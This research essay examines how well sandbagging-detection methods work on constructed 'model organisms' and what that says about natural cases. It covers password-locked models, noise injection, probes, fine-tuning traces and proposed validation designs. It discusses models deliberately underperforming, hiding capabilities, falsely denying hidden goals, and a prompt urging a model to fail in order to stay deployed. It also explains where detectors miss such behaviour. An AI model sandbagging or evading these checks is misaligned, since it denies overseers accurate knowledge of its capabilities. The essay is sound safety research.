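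But the UK's AI Security Institute, in its account of the auditing game, suggests that genuinely deceptive models might be easier to detect because they would probably need to reason about when and how to sandbag. Natural cases could therefore be both harder to elicit and easier to detect, at least for someone who can read the model's reasoning. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models are probably easier to catch than adversarial ones.

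Underperformance could also arise without any goal behind it. Taylor and colleagues mention that attempts to remove a dangerous skill may only suppress it, and that training against refusals might replace visible refusals with poor answers. Both cases are probably closer to a password lock than scheming is, since neither requires the model to reason about the test.

Salience and exploration matter mainly for elicitation. They affect a decomposition only if the analyst adds answers from after fine-tuning. A decomposition depends much more on which items a model fails. The locked models learn to fail the way one particular weaker model does, and there is no reason to expect natural causes to produce that pattern. Over-cautious refusals would cluster by topic and cut-off answers would cluster on long problems, so a formula calibrated on models that imitate a weaker one could easily give wrong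 results for both.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

A method might also succeed on constructed models by detecting side effects of their construction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. These organisms had been trained to hold false beliefs, imitate harmful advice, love cats or keep a word secret, but not to underperform on tests.

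The researchers gave both versions of each model the same random web texts. They averaged the difference between the two versions' internal activations over the first five tokens and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with baking. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

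The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also made the planted behaviour harder to instil. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

A natural case of underperformance may have no such trace, so a detector that relied on it would fail there. Taylor and colleagues gave their honest models odd habits partly to stop the auditors from winning just by noticing which models had been fine-tuned.

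A decomposition based only on answers can't use the traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations, but fine-tuning can change the answers too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that builders should check whether a model organism keeps its general abilities and still writes naturally, as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour. None of the eleven earlier works they reviewed fully reported general chat ability. In one pair, both models showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

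They also re-examined 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, significantly improved both scores.

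Damage of this kind could make a decomposition look better than it is. The mixture formula counts garbled answers as unwillingness, so the researcher may mistake them for a successful detection. The researcher can check for this by running the same decomposition on the answers the model gives with the password. The model is then no longer holding back but is still damaged, so a willingness estimate that stays low probably reflects the damage.

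The way a model is constructed can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues tested the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The 19 models share only three quirks and a few training recipes, so the correlation is less certain than it looks. But among the 80 retrained models, the logit lens also improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most.

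### Transfer from one constructed model to another

Several methods have lost much of their power when researchers moved them from one kind of constructed model to another. Noise injection is one example. Taylor and colleagues measured its effect by dividing a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its original accuracy. For models prompted to sandbag, this ratio had typically been about 2. For their locked models, it averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. A cutoff of 1.5 would seem sensible based on the prompted results, but it would miss a typical locked model.

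They also trained probes on a small model that they had prompted either to answer honestly or to sandbag, and applied the probes to the locked models. Cedar's readings were higher than the honest reference model's on computer-security challenges and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, where Cedar was also underperforming. Oak's readings were consistently lower than the reference model's, and supplying its password made no difference. One possible reason is that the probes learned to detect the effect of the instruction to sandbag, which the locked models do not have.

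Methods can fail to transfer even between locked models. Earlier studies restored hidden performance by training locked models to stop refusing harmful requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this, accuracy mostly fell. They note that the earlier studies often used training data much more similar to the tests, which may explain the difference.

*AuditBench* (2026) found a similar problem with 56 models that had 14 hidden behaviours between them. Results on models trained on synthetic documents often failed to generalise to models trained on example conversations. It recommends validating auditing tools on many types of model, because nobody knows which type best approximates future ones.

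Broad training data may, however, solve some transfer problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained statements that the model should have known were false. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. Their best probe separated the two sets of denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, although an earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

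It is less clear whether the probes would help with sandbagging. They are meant to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that their locked models may lack any robust conception of themselves as underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Boxo and colleagues as part of the evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. A probe that detects a false denial could therefore miss a deliberately poor answer to a mathematics question.

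The result closest to a natural case comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025). Adding noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed although nobody had instructed it to. But this is one model in a setting chosen by researchers, and the weak results on Cedar and Oak suggest that success depends heavily on how a model came to underperform.

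### What a failure on constructed models means

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to use constructed models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that, when misalignment occurs naturally, the true answer is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control.

A common defence of these tests is that failure is informative even if success isn't, because a method that can't recover a capability researchers hid in a simple way shouldn't be trusted on a harder natural case. This is a good argument when the constructed case is easier for that method.

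Suppose there is a 50% probability that a method works on natural cases. Suppose also that, on an easy constructed test, a method that works on natural cases passes 90% of the time and one that fails on them passes 50% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the method works only to 64%, but a failure lowers it to 17%. If the test is instead harder than natural cases, and the pass rates are 40% and 10%, a pass raises the probability to 80%, while a failure lowers it only to 40%. These pass rates are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how difficult the test is.

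Some locked models are probably harder to assess than naturally underperforming ones, for some methods. If a lock imitates a weaker model perfectly, no decomposition can recover the hidden capability from right and wrong answers. A natural model that skips half its questions at random would be much easier to assess. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal planned underperformance but miss a lock, which requires no reasoning. Training against refusals, which failed on Cedar and Oak, might work well on an ordinary model whose only problem is that it refuses too much.

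A method can therefore fail on locked models and still work on some natural ones. We would need other evidence that it works, however, and there is no such evidence for a decomposition that fails on every constructed case.

### Instructed and real faking in people

Psychologists face a similar problem when they develop tests for feigned impairment, such as faked memory loss after an accident. In a *simulation design*, they instruct volunteers to fake an impairment and compare them with people who answer honestly. In a *known-groups design*, they compare two groups of patients, those whom clinicians have independently judged to be faking and those judged to be genuine.

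Simulation designs resemble tests on prompted models because the researcher knows who was told to fake memory loss. However, volunteers have less to gain than someone claiming compensation, and they may have a different idea of what memory loss looks like. Known-groups designs study people with real incentives, but clinicians have to infer who is faking. They may rely on a financial or legal motive combined with failure on other tests of effort, or on complaints that contradict the patient's records. Scores below chance are stronger evidence, but a careful faker can avoid them.

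Errors in these labels can distort results in either direction. Researchers usually report the difference between the groups as an effect size, d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If the true d is 2 but a fifth of the patients labelled as fakers are genuine, the observed d falls to about 1.4, which makes a good test look mediocre.

The opposite happens if clinicians recognise only the more obvious fakers. Suppose they identify only the half who do worst on another effort test, and the study leaves out the rest. If that test correlates at 0.5 with the new one among fakers, the observed d rises to about 2.5, and the new test looks better than it is because the subtler fakers are missing.

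A known-groups study of ordinary language models would have the same difficulties. Researchers could label a model as holding back if its score rose sharply after fine-tuning on one demonstration. But honest models can improve too, as Baobab did in the auditing game, and models that hold back but resist fine-tuning would be labeled honest. A decomposition that agreed with these labels might share their errors.

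Research on careless survey answers raises a similar concern about person-fit statistics. Researchers can easily simulate carelessness as random answering, which l_z detects best, but real respondents may instead give the same answer to every item or lose concentration halfway. Items that ask for a particular response can identify some careless respondents, but only those who aren't paying attention at that moment. A detection rate for simulated random answers is therefore a poor guide to how many careless respondents a statistic would find in a real survey.

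### Designs that would support the inference better

A stronger validation study would calibrate a decomposition on some ways of holding back and test it on another, because success may not carry over between them. The single-layer intervention of Tan and colleagues succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models (95% Wilson interval 69% to 93%), but failed on every circuit-broken model. The interval was a reasonable estimate of its success rate on more models of the first three kinds, but not on a new kind.

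To test a decomposition, researchers could use models that imitate a weaker one, choose wrong answers deliberately, fail only hard items, or respond to a cue that they are being evaluated. They would leave out one kind of model at a time, choose the formula, loadings and cutoffs using the rest, and test on the kind they left out. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind.

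Even consistent success on constructed models would leave considerable doubt about natural underperformance. Suppose a method works on all five ways of holding back that were tested, and those five are a random sample of the ways that occur. At 95% confidence, the method could still fail on up to 45% of all the ways, since a method that works on only 55% of them would pass all five tests about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). And the sample isn't random, because researchers choose ways of holding back that they know how to build.

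It would also help to vary the cause of underperformance. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models data-analysis questions and a reason to fail them. The prompt stated that the model had already answered 10 questions correctly, that models with more than 10 correct answers would have capabilities removed, and that the model needed to score low on the current question to remain deployed. Nobody trained the models to give wrong answers, although the last part of the prompt comes close to an instruction to do so.

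The study used only questions that the same model had answered correctly without this incentive. That provides a known answer, but a model can get a question right once by luck. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. If we keep only the questions it got right the first time, an honest second attempt would score about 76%. A decomposition should therefore be judged against a second run without the incentive, not against 100%.

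Researchers could test for construction artefacts by varying the strength of the lock. Wang and colleagues make their models more natural by averaging the original and trained weights:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the trained weights, and q runs from 0 to 1. Applied to a password-locked model, this would produce a series of models that come progressively closer to the original. The researcher would measure each model's scores with and without the password and compare them with the decomposition's estimates. If the estimates got worse as the models became more natural, even where a large gap remained, the method may have been relying on damage from the training. At q = 0 nothing is hidden, so any estimated hidden capability is an error.

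Harmlessly fine-tuned controls should train on the same prompts and for the same number of steps as the locked models, but with strong answers whether or not the password is present. They would then share many of the traces of fine-tuning but have no hidden capabilities.

Finally, the researchers should fix the rule for success before seeing any results. They might require the gap recovered to be between 0.8 and 1.2 on every kind of holding back left out of the calibration, and the overstatement to be at most five points on every control. They could then apply the unchanged method to ordinary models and publish its estimates before trying to elicit better performance from those models. If the models with the largest estimated hidden capability improved most, and by about the predicted amount, that would be evidence about natural underperformance itself.
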